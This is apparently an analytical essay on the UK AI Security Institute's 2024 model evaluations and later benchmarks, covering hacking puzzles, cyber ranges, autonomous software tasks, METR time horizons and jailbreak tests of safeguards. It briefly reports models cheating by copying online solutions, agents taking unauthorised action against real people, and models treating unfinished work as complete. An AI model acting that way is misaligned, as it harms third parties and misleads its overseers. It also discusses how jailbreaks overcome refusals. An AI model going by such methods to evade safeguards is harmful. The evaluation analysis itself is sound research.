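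Ten puzzles are also very few for this purpose. Each is worth 10 percentage points, so a model can score 50% or 60% but nothing in between. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range of true success rates compatible with a result, shows how little such a score pins down. For a share *p* of *n* puzzles solved, it runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

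where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A model that solved 5 out of 10 puzzles would have an interval of about 24% to 76%. With 45 solved out of 83, the interval would be much narrower, about 44% to 65%. Both calculations treat the puzzles as a random sample of similar ones, which is generous to a set that a few experts wrote.

A large effect of leaked solutions could therefore have gone unnoticed. If a model solved 55% of the public puzzles but could solve only 35% of equally hard unseen ones, it would still have about a one in four chance of solving at least five of the ten private puzzles, and a nearly even chance of solving at least four. Either result might be judged comparable to its public score. Seeing the same pattern in several models is slightly stronger evidence against such an effect, but they all attempted the same ten puzzles, which may have happened to be easy for every model.

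Both puzzle sets were public, but even the best models failed many high-school puzzles and most types of university puzzle, which is some evidence against wholesale memorisation. This evidence is stronger if solutions were online before the models' training ended, but AISI did not discuss whether they were. The models had probably read explanations of similar puzzles and learned the usual tricks from them, as human competitors do. These tricks would also work on private puzzles, so the check could only have caught models that remembered particular answers.

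A model with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. Evaluators at the American standards agency NIST found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did this three times on Cybench, a set of 40 public puzzles. In one case it downloaded an online write-up and submitted the flag it found there. OpenAI's o3 did it once, and the evaluators found no cases among the older models they checked, including GPT-4o. This was probably a small risk in April 2024, but it has grown since. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. An automatic marker accepts a correct flag even if the model copied it, so evaluators now also have to read what the model did.

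### A dozen puzzles, and what puzzles leave out

The university set had only two more puzzles than the private one, so its scores are almost as uncertain. If a model solved 3 of the 12, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 53%. AISI's finding about types of puzzle is weaker still, because it divides the 12 among several types. If two of them were cryptography puzzles and a model solved neither, its true success rate on such puzzles could be as high as 66%. There is little reason to doubt that the university puzzles were harder, since they were written for more advanced students, but it is uncertain how large the gap was and which skills the models lacked.

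More puzzles would have made the scores more precise, but the test would still not have resembled a real attack. AISI cautioned that the public puzzles were educational and might not test the most relevant areas of hacking. Someone solving a puzzle knows that a weakness exists and that finding it will produce a flag, whereas someone attacking a company has to choose a target and search systems that may have no usable flaw, while staff may be watching for intruders. Many attacks also begin by deceiving an employee. In May 2024, AISI said it was developing tests of such deception, of finding flaws in code and of longer tasks in realistic settings.

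These omissions make it hard to estimate danger from a puzzle score. A model may solve the puzzles but be unable to string the steps of an attack together, or fail them and still help a criminal write a convincing email. The scores alone therefore could not establish that language models were "limited tools" for attackers, as a subheading in Infosecurity Magazine called them. The problem remained after the puzzles became harder. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that evaluators were still testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals".

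### From puzzles to simulated networks

Later models were better at hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year of human experience. By late 2025 the best models succeeded half the time, and one had completed tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Models still had trouble with a cyber range, a network of computers that evaluators build as a practice target. AISI published results for the first three of one range's nine flags, and models rarely captured the second or third.

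In April 2026 a model completed an entire cyber range for the first time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, steal login details and move from machine to machine.

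Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 17 or 18 steps, which is more than halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported 2 of 10, based on AISI's earlier results.

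Ten attempts is a small sample, as ten puzzles was in 2024. The 95% confidence intervals for 3 and 6 successes out of 10 are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, which overlap so much that the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. But one success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, so the newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. Repeated attempts at one network measure how reliably a model can break into it, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do against others.

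AISI also says its ranges are easier than many real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart jointly found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, also trailed the leading American closed models.

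AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. The 2024 hacking tests measured only whether a model could find a flag.

The April 2024 result of "more than half of the high-school puzzles" and the May 2026 result of "6 out of 10 attacks" are not directly comparable. A puzzle score is the share of separate problems that a model solved at least once in three tries. The figure for The Last Ones is the share of attempts in which a model completed one long problem. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry any, it would finish only 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. At 90% per step, it would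 finish about 3%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model can do well on individual puzzles and rarely complete an attack.

The models also had different resources. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for each attempt at a range, and found that the newest models were still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, found that each doubling of the computing power used during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount. Part of any improvement since 2024 may therefore come from letting models work for longer.

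AISI does not combine the two kinds of test in its trend estimates. It uses a suite of separate tasks, each with a measured or estimated completion time for a human expert, and leaves out the ranges because it has only two. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and came close to the limit of what the suite could measure. The May 2024 post gave no human times for its puzzles, so they cannot be placed on this scale.

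A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same tasks. AISI has done this with the easier part of its suite, and its chart of the results covers models released since November 2022. Some of the five models from May 2024 may well be on the chart, but readers cannot tell which, because AISI never named them.

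## Software tasks done by models without supervision

AISI also used its hacking tools to test ordinary software work. A model received a task, such as making a web server, and worked on it without anyone approving or correcting its steps. AISI worried that people could use such systems to cause harm and that the systems might do things nobody intended. The test measured how much digital work a model could finish by itself and did not directly measure either danger.

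### How a model carries out a task

AISI based its scaffold on ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. With this method, the model alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking an action.

One of AISI's examples of a short task was fixing a problem on a Linux machine. In an invented version, the model learns that the machine's web server will not start and that it has to get it running:

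1. The model reasons that the server probably left an error message, and uses the command line to ask for the server's status.
2. The scaffold returns the output. The server stopped at line 14 of its settings file because it did not recognise the word "lisen".
3. The model opens the file, sees that the word should be "listen" and corrects it.
4. It starts the server again and gets no error.
5. It requests the front page to check that the server works, receives the page and declares the task complete.

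None of these steps is hard, but each depends on the one before, and the model has to notice when something has gone wrong. If it skipped the last step and the server was sending out blank pages, it would wrongly report success. Models of the time could also get stuck on their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at METR in which the April 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and gave up.

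AISI limited each attempt to 300,000 tokens on a short-horizon task and 10 million on a long-horizon one. The number of steps this allowed depends on which tokens AISI counted. If each step added 1,000 tokens of text and only new text counted, a model could take 300 steps on a short task and 10,000 on a long one. A language model also processes the earlier text again at each step. If that counted too, *n* steps would use 500*n*(*n* + 1) tokens, and the model would reach the limit after 24 steps on a short task and about 140 on a long one. The limits may explain some of the failures, but AISI did not report how many attempts ran out of tokens.

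### The check on the scaffold

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, so AISI tested its own scaffold on GAIA, a public benchmark with three difficulty levels for general AI assistants. AISI's scaffold scored 25%, compared with 24% for a scaffold called FRIDAY and 32% for the leader, MAE v0.1. AISI concluded that its scaffold gave models support "close to the state-of-the-art".

This is a reasonable description of second place, although the leader scored more than a quarter higher. AISI did not say which model it used for the check, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than the scaffolds. GAIA also supplied some of the short-horizon tasks, so a scaffold well suited to GAIA would do well on both the check and the test. A GAIA score is weaker evidence for tasks lasting many hours, because the scaffold has to manage far more accumulated text.

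*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did significantly worse on the same tasks when METR moved them from its own testing software to AISI's Inspect. The length of task that METR estimated GPT-4o could complete half the time fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it is a fair guide to the models of that period. A change of this size could have noticeably moved AISI's short-horizon scores, but it is small compared with the gap between a few minutes and four hours.

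For OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues used a more elaborate scaffold in which the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and then scores all six. The scaffold runs the command with the highest score. AISI wrote in May 2024 that it was trying more kinds of scaffold, including some in which several agents work together.

### The tasks and the scores

AISI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated an expert software engineer would need. Some tasks had several variants of similar difficulty, such as different faults on a Linux machine.

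| | Short-horizon tasks | Long-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time | Under 1 hour | Over 4 hours, up to 20 |
| Examples | Fixing a Linux machine, making a web server | Building a web app, improving an agent framework |
| Sources | GAIA, METR and one task by AISI | METR and one task by AISI |
| Runs per variant | 10 | 5 |
| Purple and Blue | Completed 20–40% | Completed none |
| Green | Completed less than 10% | Probably not tested |

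AISI's headline that two models "completed short-horizon agent tasks" is generous. The two models, Purple and Blue, failed at least 60% of the time on these tasks, which were jobs of less than an hour.

The averages do not show whether the models always failed the same tasks or sometimes succeeded at each one. Later data suggest a mixture. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

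Leaked solutions could have raised the short-horizon scores. GAIA is public, and AISI cites a public example set for the METR tasks. AISI wrote ten private hacking puzzles to check for this, but for these software tasks it wrote only one of each length and did not compare results on those with results on the others. Leaks cannot have raised the long-horizon scores, which were zero.

The human times are also less exact than the categories make them look. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from one of METR's own software projects and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. It would count as a short-horizon task in AISI's scheme only if the maintainer's time were used.

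Estimates of how long a task takes are rough, even for a fixed kind of worker. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of a task's true length. AISI reported no results for tasks of one to four hours, which helped keep its two groups distinct. Estimates in both groups could be wrong by a factor of nearly two without the groups overlapping. But the omission also left out a range in which the models may have begun to fail. AISI did not explain the omission, but suitable tasks may have been scarce, as *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 of that length in the data behind METR's 2025 results.

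### Good plans and poor follow-through

AISI examined the models' failed attempts. On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but did not test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes. They sometimes invented restrictions or treated unfinished parts of the work as complete.

This fits poorly with the headline that the models were "unable to plan and execute sequences of actions" for more complex tasks. By AISI's own account, they could make at least an initial plan but had trouble carrying it out. The headline is easier to defend if planning includes revising a plan when something goes wrong, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the models did not know how to approach the work.

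Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 31 randomly chosen failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Twelve came from repeating an action that had already failed. In eight, the model gave up or submitted its answer too early, often without checking it. Six came from faulty arithmetic or reasoning, and only four from poor planning or tool choice. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 31 runs from about 5% to 29%, so planning was very likely a minority cause in METR's tests. These counts could still understate its importance on long tasks, because a model that gets stuck at the beginning never reaches the point where a weak plan would fail.

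AISI did not publish counts for its failure types or say how many attempts it had read. The institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, later analysed test runs more systematically. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 records of test runs for faults in the tests as well as in the models, including refusals and tools that did not work properly. The May 2024 post does not mention checking for either.

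The models scored zero on long tasks, but AISI counted only tasks they fully completed, and it noted that some models had reached initial milestones. It did not describe the milestones, so it is unclear whether a model had written half of a web app or only set up an empty project.

### How much can zero successes rule out?

A model with a chance *p* of completing a task at each attempt fails all five runs with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that five failures leave plausible, at the usual one-sided 95% level:

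*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

A model that could complete a task almost half the time would fail all five runs about once in twenty, so five failures at a single variant are weak evidence that the model cannot do it.

Failures at many variants are much stronger evidence about the average success rate. With ten failed attempts, the upper bound on that rate falls to about 26%, with 25 it is 11%, and with 50 it is 6%. AISI's text does not give the number of long-horizon variants, so the bound for its test could be any of these or lower.

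The smaller bounds apply only to the tasks that AISI used. If a model can always do some tasks and never others, 50 attempts at ten variants amount to only ten observations, and a model that failed all ten might still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks. The results show that Purple and Blue completed none of the long tasks they tried with this scaffold, which is narrower than AISI's conclusion that "no current models" could tackle long-horizon tasks.

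The true success rate was probably low all the same. METR's later work provides a way to estimate it.

### METR's estimates for the models of early 2024

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert for a model to still have a 50% chance of completing it. The model may finish much faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for two hours.

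To find the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half. The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In METR's revised estimates from January 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes, with 95% intervals running from 1.6 to about 7 minutes. The estimates are about four minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and about three for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which were also public in April 2024. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for all four models is roughly half a minute.

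Take a model with a horizon of four minutes that succeeds 80% of the time on half-minute tasks. These two values give β = 2/3, and the curve then predicts the following:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 21% |
| 1 hour | 14% |
| 4 hours | 6% |
| 20 hours | 2% |

The predictions for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes match the 20–40% that Purple and Blue achieved on short tasks. For long tasks, the curve predicts so few successes that AISI might well have seen none. If the success rate were 4%, 40 independent attempts would all fail about one time in five. The match may be partly luck, because AISI did not publish the lengths of its individual tasks and used a different mix of tasks. The curve may also overestimate success on longer tasks. It gives 14% for hour-long software tasks in late 2023, but AISI later put the rate at under 5%.

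If the curve is roughly right, the models would have completed between 6% and 14% of the tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that AISI left out, and fewer if AISI's later figure is the better guide. According to the curve, success was already poor on half-hour tasks and became steadily rarer as tasks got longer, which is a simpler explanation of the results than a special inability to handle long tasks.

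### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR's estimates have since risen by a factor of more than 200. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from its January 2026 table, and the intervals are at the 95% level:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, second version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
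| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 | About 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The rise from four minutes to 16 hours is nearly eight doublings in about two years, or one roughly every three months. If the latest estimate is right, the best model would now complete tasks of up to 16 hours more often than not, which covers most long-horizon tasks like those Purple and Blue failed.

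When METR posted the Mythos Preview estimate on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that the model cannot do to place it on the scale. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Human testers had timed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the times for the rest.

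A few tasks can change the top estimates a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a small group of research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for these models in the table may be somewhat high. Models still improved enormously, since even a five-hour horizon would be 75 times as long as a four-minute one.

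Equal multiples of a time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of April 2024 were at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range. Almost three of the eight doublings since then took place within it, so they represent less progress than the later ones. The models of early 2024 were also closer to managing half-hour tasks than their four-minute horizons suggest.

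AISI's later results show the same trend, but with lower success rates than METR's. AISI reported that by late 2025 the best models completed hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time, while METR's estimate for GPT-5 implies a success rate well above half at that length. Different tasks and scaffolds could explain the difference.

### Does the progress carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Much real software work is vaguer and depends on what colleagues already know. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but that scores on both kinds improved at a similar rate across models released up to early 2025.

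Time horizons also vary greatly by subject. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's creators reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and said they trusted the long-run rate of improvement more than the number for any single model (METR, 2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Naam also disputes the rate. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve. But his evidence concerns actual work by recent models, which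 the comparison by Kwa and colleagues did not cover.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models kept improving on tasks with checkable results but were weaker on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations and produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

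## Jailbreak tests of the models' safeguards

The jailbreak tests measured whether the models' safeguards would stop them from helping someone with bad intentions. AISI asked Red, Purple, Green and Blue explicitly harmful questions, first without an attack and then with one designed to overcome a refusal.

### The harmful questions

AISI used one public and one private set of questions. The public questions came from 510 harmful requests that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues presented in *HarmBench* (2024). They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote requests that most people would not want a public model to fulfil. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment.

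AISI took its questions from HarmBench's 200 "standard behaviours", which are short requests without background material. Another 100 requests, the "contextual behaviours", include such material, for example a profile of a voter whom the user wants to mislead. Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, designed the contextual requests so that a search engine would be little help with them, but did not require this of the standard ones, which they modelled partly on an older set called AdvBench. One of the researchers found that Google could answer 10 of 20 AdvBench requests but none of 20 contextual ones. A model that answers a standard request may therefore add little to what a search would find. Models also answered the contextual requests considerably more often in the HarmBench tests, so AISI left out the part of the collection where models did worst.

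Another drawback of a public set is that developers can train their models on it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for this kind of safety training. A model could learn to refuse the HarmBench requests and still answer similar ones. This was probably a small problem in April 2024, when HarmBench was two months old.

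AISI's private questions concerned "particular capabilities of concern" and were limited to harmful information that people are unlikely to need for a legitimate purpose. This limit matters because students and researchers have good reasons to ask many questions that sound dangerous, and a model that answers them has not necessarily failed. AISI did not publish the subjects of the private questions or how many there were.

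### What made the attacks "basic"

AISI developed a separate attack for each of the four models, tuning it on a small group of questions and measuring its success rate on others. If a team tries a hundred prompts on 20 questions and keeps the most successful one, part of that prompt's score is luck, and it will probably do worse on new questions. AISI's published rates avoid this bias because they exclude the questions used for tuning.

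AISI called the attacks "relatively basic". They were text prompts that needed no privileged access and very little computing power, so anyone who had one could have used it on many questions.

Finding such an attack may be much harder than using it. AISI did not report how long its staff worked on the attacks or how many ideas failed first. Its staff were also specialists, and the post listed the "plausibility of users finding and employing specific attacks" among the things AISI wanted to measure better. The word "basic" in the headline about "basic jailbreaks" therefore describes the finished attacks, though readers could easily take it to mean that an ordinary user could have invented them.

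Using a different attack for each model made sense if AISI wanted to find out whether each model had a serious weakness. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No method worked on every model, and every model did badly against at least one method. If AISI had used a single attack on all four models, a low score might have meant only that the attack didn't suit that model.

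### How often the models complied

In the text of its post, AISI gave only one exact compliance rate. Green went along with 28% of the private harmful questions when AISI simply asked them. AISI showed the other rates in a bar chart, which Data Phoenix described in the most detail. Its figures for the private questions are:

| | First answer | Most compliant of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8–28% | Not given |
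| AISI's attack | 56–100% | Nearly 100% |

Other outlets gave more precise but conflicting figures for five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine reported 90% to 100%, and Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported 98% to 100%. iStart's *AI guardrails tumble* reported that three of the models reached nearly 100%, which would fit a fourth model being closer to 90%. The outlets may also have taken their figures from different bars in AISI's results, which charted the public and private questions separately. AISI's statement that every model complied at least once on "almost every question" is compatible with all these figures.

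The first-answer rates vary more between models than the five-attempt rates, which are close to the maximum for every model. Even at the lowest first-answer rate, 56%, a model would comply at least once in five attempts on 98% of questions if its chance of complying were the same for every question and its attempts were independent.

The attack probably explains only part of the difference between Green's 28% and nearly 100%. AISI described repeated attempts only for the attacks, so the 28% is probably a rate for single answers, and asking five times without an attack would also have produced more answers. On the same assumptions as before, five attempts would raise a rate of 28% to 81% and a rate of 8% to 34%. The true increases would probably have been smaller, because some questions are milder than others. It is fairer to compare first answers, where the rates were 8–28% without an attack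 and 56–100% with one. Even if Green was the model at 56%, the attack doubled its rate.

Compliance without an attack is in some ways the more troubling result, because it takes no effort or skill to obtain. Green's rate is uncertain because AISI did not say how many private questions it used. If there were 50, 28% would be 14 answers, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 42%. AISI also did not say whether each developer's own rules prohibited every question. An answer shows faulty safeguards only if the developer prohibited the question; otherwise the model is doing what its developer intended, even if AISI would have preferred a refusal.

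AISI didn't define "highly vulnerable", but the models would meet almost any reasonable definition. A safeguard that fails at least once in five attempts on nearly every question gives little protection against someone who already has the attack and is willing to retry it.

### Why AISI also measured correctness

A person who gets past a model's refusal may still receive a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated an attack that an earlier paper had reported as working 43% of the time against GPT-4. The published example, which was cut short, seemed to show the model starting to give dangerous instructions, but the full answers Souly and colleagues got were generally vacuous or incoherent.

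They concluded that many researchers had exaggerated their success by counting every answer that was not an explicit refusal. The simplest automatic method of this kind looks for typical refusal phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores were on average 0.48 higher than those of human raters. The StrongREJECT grader, which Souly and colleagues designed as a replacement, was only 0.01 too high. It uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing the answer is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

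score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

AISI based its compliance grader on this one and added grading by human experts. It did not say whether it kept the ratings of how specific and convincing an answer was, or what score counted as compliance. If it kept only the judgment of whether the model refused, a vague answer would have counted as full compliance. AISI also did not report how often the grader agreed with humans on these questions, though it did for chemistry and biology.

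Grading mistakes matter more when only the most compliant of five answers counts. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of refusals as compliance, a model that always refuses will appear to comply with almost 10% of questions over five attempts. Mistakes at this rate could have raised AISI's five-attempt figures slightly but could not have produced rates near 100%.

Souly and colleagues found that named models were similarly vulnerable. A revised version of their paper covers 37 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Most attacks scored poorly, and the best single attack scored 0.74 on each model. But an attacker who could choose the best of the 37 for each question would score at least 0.95 on all three models. This figure is probably a little high, since choosing the highest score for each question also favors scores that the grader mistakenly set too high.

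Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks themselves were making the answers worse. Low scores on harmful questions could not confirm this, because a model's safety training can also lead to poor answers. To separate the two effects, they first ran the attacks on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, which answered harmful questions with or without an attack. They then tested GPT-4o by applying the attacks to harmless general-knowledge questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

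AISI therefore had to consider whether its own attacks had the same effect. It could not check the harmful answers, because neither set of harmful questions came with correct answers that it could report. Instead it followed the second StrongREJECT experiment. It wrote private harmless questions on subjects similar to its private harmful ones, and compared the models' correctness with and without the attack. It found no "substantial decrease" in correctness.

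AISI did not publish the scores, the number of questions or how large a drop it would have considered substantial. The result makes a collapse in quality unlikely, but a loss of a few percentage points might have gone undetected.

### From harmless questions to harmful ones

AISI reasoned that if an attack confuses a model, it should also make the model's answers to harmless questions less correct. If those answers stay as correct as before, the attack is probably not confusing the model, and its answers to harmful questions may be as good as its knowledge allows. AISI concluded that models "may supply correct as well as compliant information".

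A model could do equally well on AISI's harmless questions before and after an attack and still give poor answers to harmful ones. A model that has learned to avoid a dangerous subject might comply after an attack but leave out essential details, and a harmless question would not trigger this behaviour. The model may also lack the dangerous knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions early evidence that developers can remove harmful material from training data without much effect on harmless abilities.

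In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the missing step. They took biology and mathematics questions with known answers and made models refuse them, instructing some models to refuse and giving others extra training. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to include sinister subjects such as bombs, and Haiku's own safeguards led it to refuse about 93% of them. The researchers could then jailbreak the models and check whether their answers were right.

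They called the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". If *B* is the share of questions that a model gets right without any refusal training, and *J* is the share it gets right among those it answers when jailbroken, then

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a model that falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics, even though both kinds often overcame refusals.

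This evidence partly supports AISI's inference. The best attacks recovered nearly all of a model's accuracy on questions it had learned to refuse, so refusal training does not necessarily make an answer worse once an attack has overcome it. AISI had also checked its own attacks and found no substantial loss, so they were probably among the less damaging ones. But Nikolić and colleagues used questions whose underlying content was harmless and which the models could certainly answer, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a model knows how to do something dangerous.

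Researchers at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreak attacks on five sets of science questions for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Models generally lost more accuracy on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of recall. In a preliminary experiment using a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

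If the same pattern held in 2024, AISI's harmless questions might have understated the damage attacks do to longer, more demanding work. The post does not describe these questions, but AISI said it was developing tests of how attacks affect longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues also had to use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, so their study has the same limitation.

AISI later judged harmful answers more directly. It reported in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the prohibited information its jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. This comparison requires a model that answers such questions freely. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The finding concerns later systems, but it makes AISI's inference about the April 2024 models more believable.

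### Rankings, filters and real harm

The compliance rates under attack cannot show which of the four models had the strongest safeguards. If one model complied with 100% of questions at the first attempt and another with 56%, the first might have weaker safeguards, or AISI might have found a better attack for it. The rates without an attack are easier to compare because AISI asked the models the same questions in the same form. On the private set, Green had the highest compliance rate without an attack.

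The results are also a poor guide to how well a finished product is protected. Many companies add separate filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and some monitor accounts and ban people who misuse them. AISI tested the models through the programming interface, so any filters developers applied there would have been active, but a chatbot built on the same model might have had more. AISI did not separate the effect of filters from that of the models' training, and it named the other layers of protection as a subject for future work.

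AISI took up that work with several developers. OpenAI reports that AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and OpenAI's internal policy guidance, far more access than it used for the April 2024 tests.

The harm a jailbroken answer can do depends on what the user still has to do afterwards. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who used models had no clear advantage, even with the safety classifiers off. Lack of skill seems to have been a bigger obstacle to that laboratory work than the safeguards. For harassment, fraud or disinformation, the text may be most of what the user needs. HarmBench covers both kinds of request, but AISI did not break its results down by subject, so readers cannot tell whether the jailbreaks worked equally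 well on both.

### Harder to break, but not unbreakable

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The main change was in the work required. For one leading system, AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that made it answer questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, they had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours.

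Once AISI had found its attacks, they worked about equally well on both systems. The May 2024 test reported only how often finished attacks succeeded, so a test like it would have given the two systems similar scores and missed the roughly 40-fold difference in the effort required. AISI's published rates from 2024 cannot serve as a baseline for this kind of progress because it did not record the effort behind them.

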